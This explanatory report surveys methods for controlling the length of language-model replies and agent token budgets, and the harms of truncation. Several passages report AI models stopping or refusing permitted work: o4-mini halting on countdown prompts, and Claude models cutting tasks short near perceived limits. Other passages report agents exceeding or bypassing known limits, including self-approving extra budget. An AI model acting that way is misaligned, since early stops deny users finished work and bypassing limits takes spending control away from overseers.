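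Markers also made some models' misses larger. On LIFEBENCH, average deviation rose for three of the seven models tested. Qwen3-4B's rose from 23% to 57%, even though its share of exact replies also rose, from 2% to 35%. In the test with passages of up to 1,000 words, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that the model treated the countdown as a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

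The markers also make replies slower and more expensive. If each takes three tokens, one for the number and two for the brackets, a 500-word reply needs about 1,500 tokens for markers and 670 for words, so the user pays for more than three times as much output. The markers count toward the output cap too. At the same rate, an 8,192-word reply would take about 35,500 tokens, more than GPT-4.1's maximum of 32,768.

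Fewer markers would use fewer tokens, but Xie and Lee chose one per word because the models they tested counted poorly even in short sentences. Stronger models may not need that many, since o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could accurately place a marker every 100 words in LIFEBENCH.

Writing a draft first recovers the lost quality. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft and then revised it with markers in the same reply, it hit the exact length 66.9% of the time and scored 5.33 for quality. Xie and Lee also tested repeated sampling in which the model could see its earlier attempts, which hit the exact length 67.4% of the time and scored 5.78 but needed about eight rounds per answer.

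### Hidden markers

Fine-tuning can teach a model to write sparser markers without instructions in the prompt. *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2025) adds special tokens to the training examples to show how many words are left. Software hides these markers from the user.

For a 25-word summary with a marker every ten words, the sequence is:

1. A marker for "25 left", then five words.
2. A marker for "20 left", then ten words.
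3. A marker for "10 left", then ten words.
4. A marker for "0 left".

The model writes all of these markers except the one that sets the target. It never has to count more than ten words at a time. With a marker every 20 words, a 500-word reply needs only about 26 extra tokens.

A model trained this way could learn to stop at the marker for zero even mid-sentence. To prevent this, Song and colleagues set the count slightly too low in 20% of the examples, so that the text continues for a word or more after that marker and the model learns to finish its sentence.

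They tested the method on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning in which the prompt gives the target length. These are the average errors in words:

| Task | Training method | At the reference text's length | At 130 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Length in the prompt | 1.56 | 7.38 |
| News summaries | Hidden markers | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Everyday dialogue | Length in the prompt | 0.24 | 18.51 |
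| Everyday dialogue | Hidden markers | 0.09 | 2.07 |

Quality scores were about the same or slightly higher with markers. The 130-word column matters more, because few of the training texts were that long. The markers probably help there because the end of the countdown looks the same in long and short replies. However, 130 words is short, and Song and colleagues left out replies that repeated themselves endlessly, which would have raised the average errors.

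### A countdown in the position encoding

A countdown can also reach the model without appearing in the text. *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length* (2019) takes the original transformer's position vector, p(t), and replaces the position with the number of tokens left:

input = token vector + p(tokens left)

In *Precise Length Control in Large Language Models*, Butcher, O'Keefe and Titchener (2024) adapted this method to modern chat models. They kept the models' rotary encoding and added the countdown as a second signal, scaled to about the same size as the token vectors. For a 100-token reply, the countdown runs from p(100) to p(1).

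During fine-tuning, the length of each example reply is already known, so the software can make every countdown end exactly where the reply does. The end token therefore always follows the same signal, which is a much more reliable cue for the model than the content alone. When the model writes a new reply, the software starts the countdown at the length the user wants.

Butcher and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 110,000 examples and tested them on news summaries of up to about 500 tokens. Mistral missed the target length by an average of 2.8 tokens and Llama by 2.4. A version of Mistral trained with target lengths in the prompt missed by 24.8. All three models' summaries were about equally similar to the reference summaries, and scores on general benchmarks mostly held up.

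An exact length target can lead a model to pad its answer, as one of their examples shows. The model had to find the meaning of "expensive rock" in a passage about Buddhism that doesn't mention it. With a target of ten tokens, it wrote "There is no answer." With a target of 200, it wrote 197 tokens, mostly by repeating the same point and summarizing parts of the passage.

A model given a maximum length doesn't need to pad its reply. To teach a model to work with a maximum, Butcher and colleagues started some of the training countdowns a random amount too high, so that replies ended before the countdown did. The model learned to treat the countdown as a limit that it need not reach. Its replies came close to low limits but often stopped well short of high ones.

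The exact countdown works badly at lengths that were rare in training. Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, fine-tuned BART, an older summarization model, with a countdown and with a signal for the fraction of the reply already written. At token 250 of 500, the fraction is 0.5, the same as at token 50 of 100, so the model learns the whole range of the signal even from short summaries. These are the shares of summaries that missed the target by more than 20 tokens:

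| Requested length in tokens | Countdown | Fraction written |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 349 | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| 500 to 549 | 37.0% | 4.3% |
| 700 to 749 | 64.8% | 10.9% |
| 950 to 999 | 95.8% | 19.8% |

Most of the training summaries were much shorter than 300 tokens, so the countdown model had rarely been trained on the signal for 900 tokens left, and this apparently disrupted the rest of the summary. The fraction works far better than the countdown for long replies, though not perfectly. One token is only 0.1% of a 1,000-token reply, so the fraction changes slowly near the end, which may explain some of the misses.

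Neither encoding adds tokens to the output, but both require changes to the model's input and further training. *PositionID* (2024) objects that changing a finished model's position encoding may damage its general abilities. Its own method puts position information into the text, through prompting or fine-tuning. Butcher and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that the damage can be small, at least in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

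### Rewards for keeping to a length

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow a limit stated in the prompt with no external count at all. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. They added "Think for N tokens" to each problem, with N between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens written − N|

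Suppose the target N is 1,000 tokens. A correct answer after 1,500 tokens earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, while a wrong answer after exactly 1,000 earns 0. A correct answer that misses the target by less than about 3,300 tokens still earns more than a wrong answer that hits it, so the reward provides little incentive to sacrifice correctness for length.

A second version treats N as a maximum. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

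0.5 + α × (N − tokens written), limited to between 0 and 1

If α is again 0.0003 and N is 1,000, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.65 after 500 tokens, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.35 after 1,500. Shorter correct answers always get more, but a correct answer over the limit still gets more than a wrong one within it. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this gradual penalty, which tolerates overruns, because a hard cut-off would give the model less to learn from.

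They report an average error of about 3% on maths, but this compares the average length of all the replies with the target. If one reply has 800 tokens and another 1,200, the error for a target of 1,000 is zero. The root-mean-square error, which measures how far individual replies tend to miss, was 18%. These are both measures before and after 500 more steps of training:

| Tasks | Error of the average length | Typical error of a single reply |
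|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3% → 3% | 18% → 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% → 11% | 31% → 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% → 24% | 43% → 33% |

With a target of 2,048 tokens, a typical miss on maths would be about 380 tokens before the extra training and 210 after it. The model was trained only on maths and did worse on other tasks. On general knowledge questions, the errors were largest for long targets, where extra reasoning was of little use. The extra training slightly lowered accuracy at high token targets, probably because the model became less likely to exceed the target on hard problems.

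Length control reduced accuracy only slightly overall. The model scored about one percentage point lower than a version trained similarly but without length targets, and the maximum-length version matched that baseline. But a small token budget can still lead to a wrong answer. In one example, the model had to find the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers. With 512 tokens, it added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right, checked the square root and reached the correct answer of 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in its 4,096-token replies as in its 512-token ones.

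Later work has applied the method to larger models and higher budgets. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with the same two rewards and budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The model was trained for about 300 steps to match a budget exactly, then for about 100 steps to use fewer tokens where possible.

Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length reward falls by 0.12 for a 400-token miss, whether the target is 500 tokens or 4,000. For ordinary writing, *LARFT* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the miss by the requested length, so a 400-word miss lowers the reward by 0.8 for a 500-word target and by 0.1 for a 4,000-word target. The much heavier penalty on short replies suits users who ask for 500 words and expect roughly that many.

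### Software that ends or extends the reasoning

A special marker separates a model's reasoning from its answer, so software can control where the reasoning ends. In Muennighoff and colleagues' method, called budget forcing, the software inserts this marker when the reasoning reaches its limit and can add the words "Final Answer:". If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software blocks the marker and adds "Wait", which usually makes the model continue.

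The researchers tested budget forcing on a 32-billion-parameter model, using problems from the 2024 AIME competition. All five test runs with budget forcing stayed within their limits. When the researchers only stated the limit in the prompt, two of five runs did, even though they had trained the model to follow such limits. They concluded that the model could not reliably count tokens.

Another experiment limited the number of reasoning steps, with each step meant to take about 100 tokens. Three of five runs stayed within the limit. When the limit allowed fewer steps, the model wrote more tokens in each, so the total hardly changed. A limit on steps, paragraphs or sections controls length only if the units stay about the same size.

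When the software cuts its reasoning short, the model has to answer from what it has worked out so far. In the complex-number problem, the software might end the reasoning just after the model has computed 104,976 and 186,624, before it has added them and taken the square root. The model can then finish the calculation in the answer, guess, or admit that it has no result. If the software has already inserted "Final Answer:", the model can do little but guess.

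Cutting off a model's reasoning can make it much less accurate. When Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to a model similar to their own L1, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points lower than L1 did with budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. L1 had learned to choose a shorter line of reasoning from the start, while budget forcing often interrupted a long one. But cutting off a model that is stuck in a loop can help. With a limit of about 30,000 reasoning tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues' model did slightly better than with no limit, because it could still give a best guess.

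Some software makes the model more likely to stop as it nears the limit. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), the software raises the scores of the end marker and the line break when the model has used about 95% of its token budget, and forces them only at the limit. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, this gives the model about 50 tokens to reach a convenient stopping point. That might be enough to finish a sentence, but it is probably too few to finish a calculation.

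Extending the reasoning has limits too. Blocking the end marker and adding "Wait" raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", continued after "Wait" and corrected the answer to three. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and too many extensions could send the model into a loop. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a token whose vector the researchers trained for the purpose. The trained token improved accuracy further where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit elsewhere.

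Software can make the length of the reasoning exact by combining the two interventions. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a procedure that adds "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop early and lets the reasoning end only when the count reaches the target. The count then always matches the target, but the model may have needed less reasoning or more.

Current serving software such as vLLM can also enforce a reasoning budget, but this does not limit the length of the answer. If a developer allows 3,500 reasoning tokens under an output cap of 4,000, a model that uses them all has about 500 left for its answer.

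### Choosing a method and leaving a margin

The published errors are hard to compare, because the tests used different models, tasks and lengths. The methods' costs and requirements differ more clearly. The token figures below are rough estimates for a 500-word reply:

| Method | Extra output tokens | What the developer needs | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count after each sentence | 150 | Control of the generation loop | No |
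| Marker before each word | 1,500 | Only a prompt | No |
| Hidden marker every 20 words | 26 | Fine-tuning | No |
| Countdown encoding | None | Fine-tuning and a modified input | No |
| Length reward | None | Reinforcement learning | No |
| Forced end of reasoning | A few | Control of the generation loop | For the reasoning only |
| Output cap | None | A setting in the request | Yes |

People using a commercial model are usually limited to prompting, retrying and using whatever controls the provider offers. Countdown markers suit short texts that need an exact word count, such as a 50-word product description, but not a 5,000-word report, where they would add about 15,000 tokens.

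A developer can combine any of these methods with a cap by asking for less than the cap allows. How much less depends on how far individual replies miss the target length. Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens, reply lengths follow a bell curve around the target, and the developer wants the cap to cut off no more than 1% of replies. With L1's original error of 18% on maths, the target has to be about 2,800 tokens. With the 10% error after more training, it can be about 3,240, which gives the model 440 more tokens to use.

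This calculation fails for methods that are usually exact but occasionally miss by a lot. Qwen3-4B hit its LIFEBENCH targets much more often with countdown markers, but its average deviation was 57%. A margin of 20% or 30% would help little with its worst replies, so a developer would also need to check for truncated replies and retry them.

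## What do agents do when they are told how much budget is left?

Many agents carry on much as they would without the information. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools, such as a web search or a command line, over many steps. In Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026), coding agents saw a live count of their remaining tokens and never mentioned it in more than 14,000 messages. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), search agents with a similar counter searched slightly more and answered slightly more questions correctly. Some Claude models have instead cut work short when they seemed to be running out of room.

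To use a budget well, an agent has to know how much is left, plan the remaining work to fit, and weigh staying within the budget against finishing the task. A counter only shows the agent how much is left.

### Counting across a whole task

An agent can make dozens of requests to a model during a single task. The model writes a short reply that calls a tool, and the software runs the tool and sends the result back in the next request, along with the conversation so far. An output cap applies to each reply separately, so it hardly limits the task as a whole. If an agent makes 40 requests, and each adds 3,000 tokens of model text and 2,000 tokens of tool results, the task uses 200,000 tokens without any reply coming near a cap of 16,000. The model also can't predict whether a tool will return 200 tokens or 20,000.

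Anthropic has built two kinds of count into its service. The older one, context awareness, shows the model how much of its context window is left. The system prompt, the instructions at the start of the conversation, includes the total, such as 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, the service adds an update such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude to use this information to keep working until the very end.

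Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the newer mechanism. A developer sets a token budget for everything Claude does in response to one user message, including reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. Anthropic's server then inserts a countdown that updates as Claude works. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens.

The budget is advisory, and only the output cap is enforced. Claude may exceed the budget if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

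The two mechanisms work on different models. In June 2026, Anthropic listed context awareness for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Task budgets are in beta for Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Task budgets do not work in Claude Code. Developers using other companies' models can write a count into the prompt themselves, as researchers have done with GPT, Gemini and Qwen models.

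### A task with a 64,000-token budget

Anthropic's sample code prompts Claude to review a codebase and propose a plan for restructuring it, with a task budget of 64,000 tokens and an output cap of 128,000. A single reply could therefore run to twice the budget before the software cut it off.

Suppose the developer lowers the cap to 16,000 tokens per reply, and the task takes four requests:

| Request | New tool results | Tokens Claude writes | Budget left |
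|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the review and list the files | 0 | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| 2. Read some files and ask for more | 18,000 | 3,000 | 39,000 |
| 3. Read those and run a search | 22,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 4. Read the results and write the plan | 6,000 | 9,000 | −3,000 |

The program resends the earlier conversation with every request, but the task budget counts each token only once. Tool results use 46,000 tokens of the budget, more than twice as many as Claude's own writing.

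When the fourth request begins, the search results leave 6,000 tokens for the plan. Claude can see this in the countdown and could write a shorter plan. If it writes 9,000 tokens anyway, the task goes 3,000 over budget and still ends normally, because 9,000 is well below the cap.

The cap can also cut Claude off while most of the budget is left. If its first reply reached 16,000 tokens, the software would truncate it with 48,000 tokens of the budget unused.

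The countdown can be wrong if the developer's own program shortens the conversation, because Anthropic's server doesn't count tokens used on messages that the program has replaced with a summary. If Claude has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens on those messages, the program has to set the remaining budget to 83,000. Otherwise, the countdown starts again from 128,000.

### What a visible counter changes

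Liu and colleagues tested agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent had separate budgets for searches and page visits. Their Budget Tracker began with brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. After every tool result, it added a note with the number of calls used and left.

These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching:

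| Tracker | Budget for each tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Without the tracker, raising the budget from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed how much the agent searched. It stopped with most of the budget unused, either because it had an answer that seemed good enough or because it was stuck. With the tracker, the agent was about as accurate with a budget of 10 calls as it had been with 100 calls and no tracker. But when both versions had a budget of 10 calls, the agent with the tracker used more of them and cost more.

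Agents had budgets of 100 calls per tool. With the tracker, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in every combination of three models and three sets of questions. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs, and the advice may account for part of them.

Planning helped more. Liu and colleagues built a second system, BATS, which keeps a checklist, adjusts it to the remaining budget, and checks each proposed answer before deciding whether to continue. With 100 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp was 12.6% without a tracker, 14.6% with one, and 18.7% with BATS. When BATS used its leftover budget for new attempts, accuracy reached 24.6%.

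Ramp Labs tested whether a counter showing the remaining budget would make coding agents use fewer tokens. Its parent company, Ramp, sells spending-control software and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need outside controls on AI spending. The main agent, GPT-5.4, had a command line as its only tool and worked on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. Each task had a starting budget of 50,000 tokens.

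Ramp Labs put a live counter in its agents' prompts, with messages such as "You have used 11,431 of your 50,000 token budget". It also warned the agents that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task. Agents from several model families never referred to the budget, and their success rates, average spending and number of turns did not change meaningfully. Ramp Labs then told the agents that their score would fall as they spent more tokens, and again saw no change. When it gave them a tool for requesting more budget, they never used it in over 5,000 turns.

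The agents didn't mention the remaining budget, but this is weak evidence that they ignored it, since a model can use a number without mentioning it. Their spending also didn't change, which is stronger evidence, although Ramp Labs gives no figures for this, so a small effect is possible.

The two experiments are compatible because the budget conflicted with the task in only one of them. Using more of the budget helps a search agent answer the question, but heeding Ramp's counter meant doing less work on a task that the agent was supposed to finish.

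### Estimating the work that remains

Knowing that 12,000 tokens are left is useful only if the agent can also tell whether the remaining work will take 5,000 or 50,000. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, web search questions, software problems from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

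The researchers recorded each agent working without a budget. For each step, they then showed the same model the run up to that point, told it how much it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. Because they asked separately, the estimates didn't add to the usage measured for the task.

In each of the 20 combinations of model and task, the five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Doing a task well did not make a model good at predicting how much budget it would use. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the problems, but only 30.3% of its predicted ranges contained the true figure when it succeeded. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and 44.3% of its ranges contained the true figure.

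The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Although these warnings came late, stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most tokens, but it also wrongly declared the task impossible most often, at 6.6% of the steps tested in successful runs.

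Models can usefully judge their budget when asked, even if agents like Ramp's don't act on it while working. Training improves a model's judgement of whether a run will succeed much more easily than its estimate of how much more of the budget the run will need. After fine-tuning on the box-pushing puzzle, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a run would succeed with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Even with added reinforcement learning, only 47% of the ranges it estimated for the remaining budget use contained the true amount.

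### Weighing the budget against finishing

In another part of Ramp Labs' experiment, an agent that reached 50,000 tokens had to either approve more budget for itself or end the run with the task incomplete. It approved more budget 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally.

The agent may have understood its budget and still approved, because it had been told to finish the task, approving carried no penalty, and stopping meant failure. But a change in wording alone shifted the approval rate by 18 percentage points, which suggests that the agent wasn't basing its decision mainly on how the work was going.

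Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tried to train agents to take a budget into account. They used Qwen3.5 models with four and nine billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, where agents complete requests by writing code over many turns. The budget limited tokens, steps or calls to other programs, and at every turn the prompt gave the total and the amount left.

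The untrained models struggled to succeed within budget even when told how much was left. One group was then trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for completing the task. Other groups were also penalised for overspending, and the best of these were substantially better than the first group at finishing within budget and at keeping to the budget on their own. All the groups received the same budget messages, so the improvement must have come from the rewards.

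Two of the rewards show how a penalty changes the decision to continue:

| Outcome | Reward without a penalty for overspending | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 |
| Over budget, whether or not the task succeeds | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the agent is close to its limit and has a probability p of finishing in time, and will overspend otherwise. Stopping now earns 0. Without the penalty, continuing earns p on average, so the agent never loses by trying. With the penalty, continuing earns

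p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

With the penalty, continuing earns a positive amount on average only if p is above one half. At p = 0.2, it earns an average of 0.2 without the penalty and −0.6 with it.

Agents trained with the fixed penalty generally stayed within budget most often. Those trained with a penalty that grows smoothly with overspending most often had the highest success rate within a particular budget. The choice of reward therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about overruns or unfinished tasks. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot used a similar stepped reward to train Kimi K3 for several levels of effort.

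The trained agents also handled budget sizes they had not seen in training, and some of the improvement carried over to a new benchmark. But the researchers trained a separate agent for each environment and type of budget, and much larger models may respond differently.

### Stopping too early

Agents can also err by giving too much weight to a limit. In September 2025, the software company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and announced that it had found unexpected behaviour in how the model managed its context window. According to Kellogg's summary of the company's longer report, in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), the model would aggressively summarise its work near the end of the window.

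fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, adds that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks prematurely near what it took to be its limit. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave precise but wrong numbers. Cognition's solution involved turning on a one-million-token window, which moved the limit much further away.

It is unclear why the model's numbers were wrong, since context awareness should have given it an exact count of its remaining tokens after every tool call. That count might not have prevented the problem, because a model can stop too soon even when its count is correct.

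Anthropic saw similar behaviour in its own work on long coding tasks and calls it "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence that the model feels anxious. With Sonnet 4.5, summarising the earlier conversation to free up space was not enough to prevent it, so Anthropic had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not behave this way, so Anthropic could run it in one continuous session.

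Claude Fable 5, a later model, still does this occasionally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions, the model may suggest starting a new session, offer to hand over its work, or cut back on what it does. This happens most often when the software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing such counts where possible, or else to tell the model that it has plenty of room.

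That advice seems to conflict with task budgets, which show Fable 5 a countdown on purpose. A countdown makes sense when the developer wants the model to wrap up by a certain point, but it can do harm when the software will free up space anyway and the model only needs to keep working.

### Limits that agent software enforces

Software outside the model can check an agent's plan before the agent spends anything. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check that predicts the agent's next tool calls and requires a new plan if they are likely to exceed the budget. The check accounts for failed calls. In one example, a tool costs 38 per call and succeeds 35% of the time, so each success costs about 109. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026), the prompt shows the agent how many tokens and tool calls remain, but a separate controller determines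 at each turn whether the agent must search or answer.

Ramp Labs also tried a separate controller, another model that decided whether to approve more tokens when the coding agent ran out. It saw the task, the files changed, and the commands and tests run. The test used 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. Approving a run scored 1 if it would succeed and 0 if it would fail, and denying always scored one half, so the controller should have approved only runs with a better than even chance of succeeding.

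These are the shares of correct decisions, including tests in which the prompt contained a recommendation from "a colleague":

| Controller | No advice | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

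Without advice, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. Ramp Labs writes that four of the six models approved almost every run, but its accuracy figures imply that all six approved between 53% and 59%. Their main weakness was therefore in telling promising runs from hopeless ones. When the prompt gave the correct chance of success for each task, every controller made the right decision every time. A separate controller doesn't have the worker's stake in finishing, but it still needs good evidence about the work.

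Docker's *Budget*, a feature of its software for running agents, lets a developer limit the money, tokens or working time that a run may use. One example sets limits of $0.50, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. The software stops the run when it crosses any of these limits and reports which one. *Budget* has no option to approve more during the run.

Docker's limit covers every agent in the run. A main agent and its helpers all draw on the same $0.50, because five helpers with $0.50 each could spend $2.50 by themselves.

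Docker checks the limits only between turns, so a run can exceed them by one turn's usage. Docker's token count, unlike the one for Anthropic's task budgets, includes all the input to every request, so text that the program resends counts again each time. In the codebase review above, the total would be 4,000 tokens after the first request, 29,000 after the second and 81,000 after the third. With a limit of 64,000, Docker would stop the run there, before Claude had written any of the plan. Under Anthropic's count, 12,000 tokens would remain after the same three requests.

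## What harm follows when a model overruns a limit or is cut off by one?

A truncated reply does harm mainly when a person or a program treats it as complete. Software may save half a file, or a benchmark may mark a model wrong for an answer the model had no room to finish. An overlong reply wastes money and can slow a service for other users. Agents also raise the question of whether they obey limits, because a few have apparently bypassed limits they knew about.

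### Truncated output that looks complete

Suppose a model writes a leaflet for a pharmacy by calling a tool that saves files. It writes the call in JSON, a text format that marks where each piece of data begins and ends:

```
{"path": "leaflet.txt", "content": "Take two tablets every six hours.
Do not take any other medicine containing paracetamol."}
```

If the reply reaches its output cap after the first sentence, the program receives this:

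```
{"path": "leaflet.txt", "content": "Take two tablets every six hours.
```

The closing quotation mark and bracket are missing, so a strict program would report an error. But some programs repair faulty JSON automatically. If one adds the two missing characters, the call becomes valid and the tool saves a leaflet that lacks the warning.

The Qwen team's open-source coding tool had this fault until March 2026. As sundapeng (2026), in *fix*, explained when submitting a correction, the tool could write half-finished files to disk without any warning. Some providers also returned the status "stop" for calls that the cap had cut off, so checking the status was not enough. The correction therefore checks the JSON as well. In simplified form:

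```
if the status is "length":       reject the call
if the JSON is incomplete:       reject the call
otherwise:                       run the call
```

The JSON check has to come before any repair, because a repaired call no longer shows that something is missing.

sundapeng's correction blocks only calls that write or edit files, on the grounds that the others fail safely. That may hold for the tools in that program, but it does not hold for every tool. If a model asks to delete the folder /data/archive/2019 and the cap cuts the path down to /data/archive, the repaired call deletes the files for every year. *Fail tool calls if ended due to max_tokens*, a draft change at the software company GitLab, would refuse to run any tool call from a reply that reached the cap.

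Rejecting a call can cause problems too. The Qwen tool's old error message didn't mention truncation, so the model could send the same oversized file repeatedly. *Large write_file failures amplify token usage* (2026), a bug report for ByteDance's agent software DeerFlow, describes how the software copied the contents of failed calls back into the conversation. The input grew from 29,324 tokens to 46,564 between two logged requests.

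Even so, a rejected call is usually better than one that runs with the wrong information. In *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a support thread for a voice-assistant service, a customer had set a cap of 250 tokens. The model generated speech and a tool call with nine arguments in the same reply, and the cap cut the call off. The software read the incomplete JSON as an empty call, which the customer's server rejected, so the tool didn't run.

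If the leaflet were ordinary prose, which has no closing bracket, a reply that ended at "Take two tablets every six hours." would look finished, and only the status would show that the cap had cut it off.

Asking another model whether a reply is complete may not reveal that it was cut off. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five models graded replies from an AI dental hygiene coach, 35 of which were truncated. All five gave the truncated replies lower marks for following instructions, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher for completeness than the other replies (0.807 vs. 0.781). The sample is small, so the difference may be noise, but a reliable grader should have scored the truncated replies clearly lower.

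An empty reply can be more dangerous than a partial one if software treats it as approval. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested pipelines in which one model reviews another's answers. In an initial run, one reviewer's text came back empty on 29% of problems, and the software counted each empty review as an approval. A provider's limit on tokens per minute caused those empty reviews, but a reply is also empty when reasoning uses up the output cap. A safer program would treat a missing verdict as a failed review.

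### How caps change test scores

A low cap can make a capable model look incapable. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, and changed only the cap:

| Output cap in tokens | Replies that reached the cap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
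| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the cap further, to 4,096 tokens, brought no improvement. The replies averaged only about 290 tokens, so nearly all had already finished under the lower cap.

At a cap of 256 tokens, the percentage of replies that reached the cap and the percentage counted as correct add up to 110.75%, so at least 10.75% of replies reached the cap and still counted as correct. In those replies, the model had presumably stated its answer and kept writing. With reasoning turned on and the same cap, the model used every token for reasoning and scored 8.4%.

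Caps can also distort comparisons between models, because some write more than others. *CleanScore* (2026) first used a cap of 320 tokens on GSM8K. OLMo-2-7B reached the cap on 25.3% of problems and scored 72.0%, while Phi-3-mini reached it on 11.3% and scored 82.0%. When the models were rerun with a larger budget, OLMo-2-7B scored 86.5% and Phi-3-mini scored 87.5%, which narrowed the gap from ten points to one.

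Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to being cut off. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% when its replies averaged about 6,066 tokens, but only 53.48% when they were limited to 1,024. The lower score is useful to a developer who plans to use the same limit, but it is a poor measure of which problems the model can solve.

The score of a model that was cut off also doesn't show what the model could do if, like L1, it had learned to fit its reasoning to the limit. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting off a Qwen model at 2,048 tokens lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions of the model trained to reason more briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3% with about the same number of tokens.

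A cap can also create an effect that isn't there. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that compared answers with and without added context. The cap cut off 50% to 53% of the answers with context and 38.6% of those without. Suppose context makes no difference to accuracy, 80% of finished answers are correct, and every truncated answer counts as wrong. The scores would then be

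with context: 50% × 80% = 40%

without context: 61.4% × 80% = 49%

Context would appear to lower the score by nine points, although it only made the replies longer. The researchers discarded the pilot and a set of 2,000 judgments by another model. Their software had extracted verdicts from that model's responses, but the model had reached its cap before finishing 63.3% of them.

Dropping truncated answers from the data avoids marking them wrong, but it changes what the score measures. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 31.2% on one set of MATH problems after the researchers had left out the 8.6% of solutions that ran out of tokens. Counting those as errors gives

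91.4% × 31.2% + 8.6% = 37.1%

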